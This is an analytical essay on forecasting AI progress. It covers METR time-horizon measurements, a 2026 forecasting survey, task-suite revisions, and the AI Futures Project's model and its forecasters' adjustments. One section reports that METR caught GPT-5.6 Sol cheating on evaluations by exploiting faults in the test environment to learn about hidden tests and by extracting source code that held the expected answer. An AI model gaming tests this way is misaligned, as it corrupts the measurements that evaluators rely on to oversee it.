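From 20 April to 11 May 2026, the survey asked AI experts, superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) and members of the public to predict the longest 80 per cent horizon that any AI model would reach by the end of the year. The longest when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results, with an 80 per cent horizon of 3.1 hours.

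Anyone who answered by 7 May did so before METR published the figure. The survey stayed open for four more days, but the institute's summary does not include how many people answered in that time or any sign that the institute told participants about Mythos.

The medians suggest that few people took the new figure into account. The public's forecast of 3 hours was already below the record, which can't fall unless METR corrects it. The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours implied only 18 more minutes of progress in almost eight months. A participant who doubted that METR would publish a longer task length before the new year could have knowingly chosen such a figure, but half the panel is unlikely to have reasoned that way. It is safest to read all three medians mainly as forecasts from the 1.5-hour baseline.

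### An old growth rate as well as an old baseline

The baseline was not the only input that may have been out of date. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced time horizons, found that the best 50 per cent horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted that growth might have sped up since 2024. Later estimates are faster. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used METR's results to estimate how quickly the 80 per cent horizon had grown since late 2024. Without Mythos, the doubling time was 4.2 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

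The table applies each published rate through the end of the year, starting from either 1.5 hours on 20 April or 3.1 hours on 8 May.

| Doubling time | Horizon and period it describes | Year-end from 1.5 hours | Year-end from 3.1 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 50 per cent, 2019 to early 2025 | 3.4 | 6.7 |
| 131 days | 50 per cent, since 2023 | 5.8 | 10.9 |
| 4.2 months | 80 per cent, since late 2024 | 6.0 | 11.2 |
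| 89 days | 50 per cent, since 2024 | 10.9 | 19.6 |

Combining the oldest growth rate with the old baseline gives 3.4 hours, which matches the experts' median, though they may not have calculated it this way. Their forecast was therefore low by any of the newer growth rates, even before Mythos. Updating only the baseline would have raised the result to 6.7 hours.

AISI's rate suits the survey question best because it describes the 80 per cent horizon, covers the recent period, and excludes the measurement that the forecaster will adjust for.

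### Carrying over the new measurement

At that rate, the trend from the old baseline reaches about 1.65 hours on 8 May. Mythos was at 3.1 hours, or 1.88 times as much. Because horizons grow by multiplication, the forecaster should measure the discrepancy as a ratio and apply the carry-over share as a power:

adjusted forecast = model forecast × (observed value / model value)^(carry-over share)

The unadjusted forecast for the end of the year is 6 hours. Carrying over the whole discrepancy (a share of 1) multiplies this by 1.88 and gives about 11 hours. Carrying over half multiplies it by the square root of 1.88, or 1.37, and gives about 8 hours. Adding the full 1.45-hour difference to the forecast would give about 7.5 hours, which carries over only a third of the discrepancy on a log scale.

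A forecaster could instead refit the trend with Mythos included, which shortens AISI's doubling time to 4.0 months. The refitted curve passes closer to Mythos, so the forecaster must remeasure the discrepancy from it. Adding the old discrepancy of 1.88 to the refitted trend would count part of it twice.

The right share depends on whether Mythos was a one-off or the start of faster growth, which AISI considers unclear. AISI's separate set of cybersecurity tasks provides some evidence that the jump was real. AISI had estimated a doubling time on these tasks of 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026, and both Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend. A quirk in METR's tasks could not explain these results. However, cybersecurity is a narrower skill, and both models were near the limit of what AISI's tasks could measure.

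Other recent forecasts have also been too low. A forecaster wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) that a prediction they had made in mid-January for METR's 50 per cent horizon in 2026 already seemed clearly too conservative by early March. In late 2025, the survey panel's median expert expected the best AI model to solve 14 per cent of a set of hard programming problems in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that performance outpaced most panelists' near-term expectations. Misses in the same direction suggest that the growth rate needs changing, as with a central bank's repeated corrections to one equation. AISI's rate already includes much of that change, so these misses are weaker support for adding a large carry-over.

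On this evidence, carrying over at least half the discrepancy seems reasonable, which puts the year-end forecast between 8 and 11 hours.

### Why a record can stand above the trend

A full carry-over is probably too much, partly because a record is the highest of several uncertain measurements. Suppose five AI models all have a true 80 per cent horizon of 2 hours, and each measurement is typically off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction. If the errors are independent, the highest of the five will average about 3 hours. A forecaster who starts from that record mistakes measurement error for progress. The effect is smaller in METR's results because the models attempt largely the same tasks and so share some of the error.

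Release timing adds to the problem. The record stays flat between major releases and then jumps, while the fitted trend rises smoothly, so the record tends to be below the trend just before a release and above it just after. The 1.5 hours in April may therefore have been a little low as a starting point for the trend, and the 3.1 hours in May a little high.

How much to discount the 3.1-hour figure for luck depends on the question. The survey question was about the longest horizon achieved, so if METR's published record determines the answer, 3.1 hours is a minimum, and lucky measurements may raise future records too. Someone estimating what AI models can really do should discount the figure more.

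### Release, testing and publication dates

An AI model's release, measurement and published result can have different dates. On its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that the gap between starting a measurement and publishing it can be significant. Testing usually takes at least one to two weeks. METR also skips some models. Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 were public but had no listed horizon.

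Time horizons are normally plotted by model release date. A chart by Poleg in *The Task Horizon* orders METR's results this way, and its latest observation is from April 2026. That observation is presumably Mythos, which METR didn't add to its results until 8 May.

The year-end calculation above uses publication dates at both ends, which works if the delay between a model's release and METR's publication of its result stays about the same. If a forecaster instead counted from Mythos's release in April to the last result METR publishes in December, the forecast would include about an extra month of growth. At a doubling time of 4.2 months, each extra month raises the forecast by 18 per cent.

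A good forecasting question specifies in advance whether an AI model must be measured by the deadline or only released by then. For example, the prediction-market question *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* (2025) counts any model released by 31 August and allows two more months for METR to publish its result.

The name of an AI model can cover more than one version. AISI tested an early version of Mythos Preview and later received a newer version, which completed a simulated cyberattack that no model had completed before. METR labels its Mythos Preview entry "early", so the 3.1-hour figure may not apply to the newer version.

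### A new task suite changes the scale

In January 2026 METR (2026) replaced version 1.0 of its task suite with version 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, raising the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR then remeasured 14 AI models. These are some of the 50 per cent horizons, in minutes.

| AI model | Suite 1.0 | Suite 1.1 | Change |
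|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

None of these models had changed, but the estimates for the older ones mostly fell and those for the newer ones rose. This shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, and the doubling time since 2024 from 109 to 89. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

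A forecaster who mixes results from the old and new task suites will mistake some of the difference between the suites for progress. The horizon appears to grow 2.3-fold from GPT-5 on the old suite to Opus 4.5 on the new one, but it grows only 1.5-fold when both models are measured on the new suite.

The forecaster also cannot convert old values with a single multiplier. In his audit of AI measurements, Costa fitted a line relating the logarithms of the old and new horizons of seven AI models measured on both suites. The slope was 1.206, whereas a slope of 1 would mean that every horizon had changed by the same percentage. Two models whose old horizons differed by a factor of 2 would therefore differ by a factor of about 2.3 on the new suite. Dividing the old 165-day doubling time by 1.206 gives 137 days, close to METR's new figure.

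With only seven models, the size of this stretch is uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the slope runs from 1.021 to 1.390, and leaving out one model at a time gives slopes from 1.126 to 1.275. Costa calculates that detecting a 10 per cent departure from a slope of 1 would take about 31 shared models. It is better to drop the old values wherever new ones exist and estimate the whole trend on version 1.1. METR considers that suite an improvement, and the suite gives more precise estimates for the strongest models.

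### The March correction

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The program had penalised steep curves, which made all of them slightly too shallow. This had raised the 50 per cent horizons of the strongest AI models and generally lowered 80 per cent horizons. METR reports that the correction reduced recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 20 per cent.

The correction improves the figures but doesn't reflect a change in AI capabilities. If a forecaster compared an uncorrected value from February with a corrected one from April, a 20 per cent reduction would hide more than a month of progress at AISI's rate. As with revised GDP figures, the remedy is to rerun the calculation with every value from the same data vintage. The 131-day and 89-day doubling times both date from before the correction.

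### Too few long tasks

When METR added Mythos, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current suite. No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours, and people had completed timed runs of only five of the 31 tasks that take at least eight hours. The lengths of the other 26 are estimates, and METR found that such estimates are often wrong by a factor of two or more.

A handful of tasks can therefore change the result for a strong model. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, Opus 4.6's 50 per cent horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the fall came from a few AI research tasks on which the model did especially well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those tasks.

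Mythos's 80 per cent horizon of 3.1 hours is well below the 16-hour limit, so it is safer to use than a 50 per cent figure near or above that limit. It still depends on the shape of the curve. In METR's tests on earlier models, reasonable alternative curves raised recent 80 per cent horizons by up to 100 per cent, about as much as the discrepancy in May. A forecaster should compare this figure only with values that METR calculated using the same curve.

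The limit may also make the year-end forecasts harder to judge. Opus 4.6's 50 per cent horizon was roughly ten times its 80 per cent horizon. At that ratio, an AI model with an 80 per cent horizon of 6 hours would have a 50 per cent horizon of about 60 hours, far beyond the longest task. METR would probably need a new suite to measure that model properly, and the result might not be comparable with the 3.1 hours.

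### Three values for GPT-5.6 Sol

The newest measurement was also the least useful, because the 50 per cent horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the model's attempts to cheat. In June METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than it had for any other public AI model tested with the same basic setup. In some tasks the model exploited faults in the test environment to learn about hidden tests, and in one it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

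| Treatment of cheating | 50 per cent horizon (hours) | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (standard method) | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Discard the attempts | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count as success | over 270 | not given |

GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly behind Opus 4.6, released months earlier, by the standard method and more than 20 times ahead of it by the most generous one. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged from other test scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks.

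A forecaster shouldn't replace a sound older measurement with any of these. Averaging them would be no better, because the gaps between them come from the choice of scoring rule, not random error. The forecaster should instead leave the central forecast unchanged and widen its range. METR's overall judgement is also a mild reason not to carry over all of Mythos's lead.

### Where the survey's forecasts stand

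As of mid-August 2026, the latest update listed on METR's results page was still the Mythos entry of 8 May. The GPT-5.6 Sol report in June gave no usable replacement, so the best published 80 per cent horizon was still 3 hours 6 minutes. That was already above the public's median forecast, but 18 minutes below the experts' median and 24 minutes below the superforecasters'.

Three months of growth at AISI's rate would have raised the best horizon to about 5 hours by then, but the published results don't show whether it got there. If METR publishes no new 80 per cent figure before the end of the year, the experts' forecast of 3.4 hours could look nearly perfect just because nobody measured a longer horizon.

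The same survey asked when an AI model would reach 80 per cent success on tasks of eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the public 2037. An out-of-date baseline can't explain the experts' answer. Even starting from 1.5 hours, a doubling every seven months would reach eight hours in September 2027, and AISI's rate would reach it in February 2027. Starting from Mythos, AISI's rate gives late October 2026. Whitfill and colleagues derive a slowdown from OpenAI's spending projections, but it starts only around 2028, too late to account for the difference. The experts must have expected progress to slow much sooner, or doubted that anyone would be able to measure it.

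## How the AI Futures Project departs from its own model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, publishes its model's forecasts separately from its forecasters' own. The model gives dates for several milestones in AI development. Each forecaster then adjusts the model's output for what it leaves out and publishes their final view as an all-things-considered forecast. Readers can therefore see how much of a forecast comes from a measured trend and how much from judgement, which they can't tell from a survey's median date.

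### How the model dates an Automated Coder

The first milestone is an Automated Coder, an AI that can do all the programming at a leading AI company. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) counts this milestone as reached if the company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

In the version released in December 2025, the forecaster starts from METR's 80 per cent time horizons and guesses how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need, perhaps one or three years of work. The model extends the trend in time horizons until it reaches that length. It plots the trend against effective compute instead of time, so the predicted date also depends on how fast companies add chips and researchers, and on how much AI speeds up the research. Repeating the calculation with many different settings gives a range of dates.

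The forecasters think each doubling of the horizon will probably take less effective compute than the one before, and this setting affects the forecast more than most. Eli Lifland, the model's first author, explains in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that an AI that can already do a hundred-year task needs few new skills to do a 500-year one, whereas going from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks means learning many. With the December settings of his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo, dropping this assumption moves the Automated Coder's date from 2029 to 2034. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa reports that the same setting could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

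The AI Futures Project's model has 33 parameters. Data support some of them and the rest are intuitive guesses, so the project doesn't trust the model completely. It publishes the model to show which trends and arguments its views depend on, and to let readers who disagree with a guess enter their own value on its website. It also publishes its final views because it thinks some of what the model omits is important.

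### titotal's criticism of the earlier model

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the model behind *AI 2027*. That model gave a probability of about 40 to 45 per cent to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the time for all of them together is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

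The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, whether it starts at 15 minutes or at a billionth of a second. The model also included no uncertainty about the 10 per cent. titotal fitted a different accelerating curve to the same data about equally well, and that curve put the 2030 horizon at only a few months.

titotal also complained about an override inside the model. The project had fitted a curve to AI scores on a set of research tasks to estimate when AI would match the best humans on them. The simulation instead used dates the forecasters chose themselves, and Lifland's range ran to January 2031, while the fitted range ended in early 2027. titotal later acknowledged that a table in the project's write-up had listed the forecasters' dates. Even so, readers can easily miss an override of an input, because the final date still looks like the model's output.

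Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They dropped one argument for the accelerating curve and agreed that a graph they had circulated did not represent the model. But they defended setting parameters by judgement, because some important factors have no data yet, and they still considered the model the least bad available. Lifland told AXRP that titotal's critique had led to changes in the model, though he found it too dismissive of this kind of work.

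Leaving out a factor for lack of data amounts to assuming it has no effect, which is also a guess. But Kwa's range of 2028 to 2049 shows that the new model is still very sensitive to how much progress accelerates.

The December model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one. The AI Futures Project attributed about one year each of the five-year difference to revised parameters, slower projected growth in compute and staff, and the compute needed for experiments. It attributed the other two years to a smaller speed-up from AI before it fully automates coding, a part of the model that titotal had also questioned. Part of the reduction in speed-up came from fixing a bug.

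### Two responses to the same doubts

With Lifland's settings, the December model gave a median of late 2030 for an Automated Coder. He published a median of mid-2032 instead and moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. His main reasons were unknown errors in the model and a possible shortage of training data, which the model doesn't represent separately.

Unknown errors normally justify only a wider range, but Lifland had some reason to think that these made the model's date too early. The old model had given December 2028 for a similar milestone, he had published 2030, and by December 2025 he thought 2030 looked more accurate. This is limited evidence, because the milestone had not arrived and he was judging one forecast by another. The corrections to the old model are better evidence, since all four parts of the five-year revision made the date later. It was reasonable to suspect that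 correcting the remaining errors would do the same.

Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, kept the model's median of late 2029 but widened the range on both sides. He gave a 9 per cent chance of dramatic change by the end of 2026, and a 6 per cent chance that general AI would still not exist in 2050. He allowed for earlier dates because of his intuition and some private information, and for later dates out of general caution and because he suspected that the recent speed-up in AI progress came from a burst of reinforcement learning that companies couldn't keep scaling as fast.

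Kokotajlo planned to revisit the forecast in one to three months and expected to move it earlier. A forecaster who expects to move a date earlier should already have moved it part of the way. Suppose he thought there was a 70 per cent chance that new information would bring his date forward by a year and a 30 per cent chance that it would push it back by a year. On average he would end up about five months earlier, and he could publish that date straight away. Outsiders cannot check whether he had already allowed for this, because the information was private and he did not say how large its effect was.

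### New data and new assumptions in April 2026

In April, Kokotajlo's median moved to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project gives Lifland's previous median as early 2032 but doesn't explain why this differs from the mid-2032 figure from December.

The new inputs were METR's results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and METR's switch to version 1.1 of its task suite. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80 per cent time horizon he assumed an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

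The forecasters base their estimate of the current doubling time partly on data and partly on judgement. Kokotajlo lowered his from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland lowered his from 5.5 to 4.5. The newest models had continued the fast trend that began in 2024, which is new evidence about AI. The trend was also steeper on METR's new suite, but partly because the tasks were different. The forecasters had also reanalysed the older results.

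The table gives rough estimates of the months until an Automated Coder under Kokotajlo's old and new values, to show which change mattered most. The calculation starts from an 80 per cent horizon of 1.5 hours, with a working year of 2,000 hours, and leaves out changes in the growth of compute and any help from AI.

| Values used | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10 per cent shorter |
|---|---|---|
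| December (5.5 months, three years) | 66 | 39 |
| Faster doubling only (4 months) | 48 | 29 |
| Lower requirement only (one year) | 57 | 37 |
| Both changes | 42 | 27 |

The faster doubling accounts for at least three quarters of the combined change in both columns. Lifland's case is consistent with this, since his median moved at least as much as Kokotajlo's although the project lists no change in the horizon he required. The April revision was therefore mainly a response to measurements, even though it included a large change of assumption.

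The April revision may still have counted Opus 4.6 twice. Its result helped set the new doubling time, and Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an AI would need to replace programmers because he was impressed by its quality. The second change is legitimate if Opus 4.6 was more useful in practice than its time horizon suggested, since a shorter horizon could then be enough. But if he was impressed by the same long tasks that METR had measured, he adjusted for the same evidence twice. The project could have made the revision easier to judge by rerunning the model with one change at a time, as it had done when comparing its old and new models.

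### Do three methods agree independently?

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two alternatives to using time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. The other, which the forecasters give the most weight, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work.

In a simplified version of the uplift method, the gain (uplift minus 1) doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's central estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The gain therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table changes one estimate at a time and counts from August 2026.

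| Estimates | Months | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's central values | 21 | May 2028 |
| Gain doubles every 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Uplift today is 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift today is 1.04 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

All these alternatives come from the project's own discussion. The 1.04 is the low end of an experiment by METR, which thought its results were too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. The 4 comes from an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff. A survey about an earlier model had given 1.25, and the project used the two to estimate a doubling time of about 3.5 months. But the 1.25 is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the 4 is a geometric mean, so some of the growth may come from comparing different groups and averages. Kokotajlo chose 5 months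 instead, partly out of respect for the opinions of Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt.

He was struck that time horizons, uplift and revenue independently gave nearly the same date, and this made him slightly more confident. He had guessed the parameters without working out the results, which is a useful safeguard, but the project acknowledges that its forecasters may have subconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views. Lifland had also seen the simplified model's results before setting his uplift parameters.

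Each method also depends on a threshold that nobody has observed. Suppose an Automated Coder will arrive when the leading company's revenue is 30 times today's. If revenue grows sixfold a year, that takes 23 months, or 31 months if the threshold is 100 times. The growth rate involves judgement too. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the forecasters expected a slowdown and used five- to sevenfold. To someone who already expects an Automated Coder in 2028, values that imply that date will probably seem more plausible, even if they haven't done the arithmetic.

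The methods also share most of the model, including its projections of compute and staff, so Kokotajlo was right to gain only a little confidence. If those projections are wrong, all three dates will be wrong in the same direction. Suppose each method is typically off by 18 months. Averaging three methods with independent errors would reduce the typical error to about 10 months, but with a correlation of 0.8 between the errors, it would still be about 17 months.

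He also moved his date one month earlier because events seemed to be unfolding at about 75 per cent of the speed in *AI 2027*, a pace that implied an Automated Coder in mid-2027. This check is not fully independent either, because he led the work on that scenario. The project's estimate of the pace had risen from about 65 per cent in April to between 70 and 90 per cent, but the project had also changed which predictions it counted.

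In a stronger test, a different person would set the parameters for each method without seeing the others' results. Lifland has done something similar for one parameter, writing down how much harder he thought some increases in task length were than others before finding out what rate of acceleration his answers implied. Kwa's model at METR offers a partial check. It has only eight parameters and doesn't use time horizons, and its median for automating 99 per cent of AI research is mid-2032. But Kwa built it by simplifying the AI Futures Model, and based its parameters on educated guesses from other forecasting models and conversations. Automating 99 per cent of AI research is also a more demanding milestone than automating coding.

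### Opposing reasons in Halstead's forecast

Brendan Halstead published his first forecasts with the project in August. With his settings, the model gave a 70 per cent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90 per cent by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60 and 80 per cent.

Several of his reasons pointed to faster progress. Nobody had updated the model's input series since December, and he now expected more investment in AI than he had then. Rumoured untapped gains from pre-training, the first stage of building a language model, could speed up progress in 2026. Preliminary results from P-Zero Research suggested that Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at choosing promising research directions, at least on tasks with checkable answers. However, AI's reasoning and its reliability in doing what people intend might improve too slowly,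 and unforeseen obstacles could arise.

Halstead therefore knew that one input was out of date and that correcting it would probably raise the probability, yet his final figure was lower than the model's. This could be justified if the reasons for delay outweighed the rest. But he gave only the total change, and very different judgements could add up to the same total. The table below illustrates this with invented adjustments to the probability by January 2030, in percentage points.

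| Reason | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| More investment than the model assumes | +4 | +1 |
| Research skill and pre-training gains | +4 | +1 |
| Slow progress in reasoning and reliability | −6 | −4 |
| Unknown obstacles | −12 | −8 |
| Total | −10 | −10 |

Suppose the project then updates the investment figures and the model's probability rises from 70 to 74 per cent. Forecaster A should remove the 4 points for investment, because the model now includes them. A's other reasons total −14, so the forecast stays at 60. If A had recorded only the total adjustment of −10, A would probably subtract 10 again and publish 64, counting the investment twice. Forecaster B had expected investment to add only 1 point. B's other reasons total −11, so B should raise the forecast to 63, because investment mattered more than B had expected.

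It would have been better to update the investment series and rerun the model before making any adjustment. The project controls both, so Halstead did not have to wait for someone else to run the model, as a weather forecaster might. But nobody can enter the pre-training rumour as a measurement, so any allowance for it has to be a judgement.

His chance of arrival between January 2030 and January 2035 stays at about 20 per cent. He moved 10 percentage points from the years before 2030 to the years after 2035, which roughly doubles the chance of arrival after 2035. This shift fits a serious obstacle that would take many years to overcome, because a modest delay would have moved much of the probability to the early 2030s.

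### How an override goes out of date

In August, Lifland gave reasons for a later date that were nearly word for word the ones he had given in December, including the comparison with the old model and the possible shortage of data. Those reasons could still be valid, but the model had changed since December, so the right size for each adjustment had probably changed too.

Lifland delays his forecast to allow for unknown errors in the model, and fixing one of them can change how long that delay should be. By August the project had replaced an approximation that would have made the Automated Coder's date too early because it ignored how much AI was already speeding up research. Once the model includes such a fix, the forecaster should remove whatever part of the delay had covered that error. Finding another mistake that made the model too fast could also justify a longer delay for those still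 hidden. Either response would be reasonable, but Lifland's explanation doesn't show which he chose.

The shortage of data raises a similar problem. If it is already slowing AI's progress in programming, the recent uplift trend includes some of that effect, and Lifland should adjust only for the shortage getting worse. Halstead, who worried about reasoning and reliability, noted that the uplift trend already reflects the current state of these problems, so a further adjustment makes sense only if they become more of a bottleneck.

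Overrides also go out of date as time passes. Suppose a forecaster thinks the wait will be a third longer than the model predicts. When the model's date is five years away, the forecaster should add 20 months, but when it is three years away, the forecaster should add only 12. Still adding 20 months at that point would lengthen the model's wait by more than half.

The project also changed the definition of what it was forecasting. Before August, it had not made clear whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. Its supplementary notes implied that they did, but some of the forecasters assumed they did not. The dates are now based on development going as fast as is technically feasible, so anyone who had added a delay for regulation has to remove it. A change in the published date between April and August may partly reflect the new definition. The project edited its notes to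 match. Keeping the old wording beside the new, with the date of each, would make the earlier forecasts easier to interpret.

### What the forecasters wrote down

The project's records are unusually open. Lifland's December forecast linked to a supplement listing all the adjustments he had considered, not just the two he emphasised. But his post gives only a combined total for those two, which makes it hard to reduce either one later.

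Kokotajlo said in advance what evidence would change his forecast. He would move to earlier dates if benchmark trends continued at the same pace or if AI revenue at least quadrupled in 2026, and to later dates if revenue doubled or grew less. He also wanted to re-estimate the model once there was a reliable trend in coding uplift, and perhaps rebuild it around uplift. He largely followed this list. Fast growth in time horizons contributed to his earlier date in April, and by August uplift had become the project's preferred method. These changes are more convincing because he named the evidence beforehand. However, he didn't say how far each result would move his forecast, and he gave numerical thresholds only for revenue.

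Halstead's best-documented override adjusts the model's forecast of the wait between an Automated Coder and the next major milestone, an AI that matches top experts at almost all mental work. He thought the model gave too much weight to a long wait because it leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up the design and production of chips. For each simulation he drew a maximum wait of two years, five years, ten years or no limit, with equal probability, so a 12-year wait could become 2, 5 or 10 years or stay at 12. To allow for steps that can't be rushed, he also gave each simulation a 25 per cent chance of a minimum wait of six months. The numbers are guesses, but anyone can change them or repeat the calculation, and the project can remove the maximum if it adds chip production to the model.

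### What cannot yet be scored

Nobody can yet tell whether these overrides improved the forecasts, because no Automated Coder had arrived by the August update. Testing the method on the past isn't a good substitute. Kwa thinks such a test of his own model is probably infeasible, because AI automated little of AI research before 2025. The AI Futures Model also depends on that automation.

The milestone's arrival may be hard to date, because a company may never have to choose between its programmers and its AI, and outsiders may not know what it would choose. The condition added in August also means that if a government or a company deliberately slows development, a late arrival won't show that the forecast was wrong. Someone will have to estimate when the milestone would have come without the slowdown.

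Some of the model's parameters can be checked sooner. Revenue data will show whether growth slows to the five- to sevenfold a year that the forecasters assumed, and repeated uplift studies using the same method could test the 5-month doubling time. Results that match would support those parameters, but not the guesses about how much uplift or revenue an Automated Coder requires.

When an Automated Coder arrives, the fair way to compare the model with the forecaster is by the probability each gave to the actual date. Halstead gave a 60 per cent chance of arrival before January 2030 and a 20 per cent chance of arrival after January 2035, while the model gave 70 per cent and about 10 per cent. The model will therefore do better if the date falls before January 2030, and Halstead will do better if it falls after January 2035. Between those dates the two are almost tied, and the outcome will be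 very weak evidence of whether he was right to override the model.
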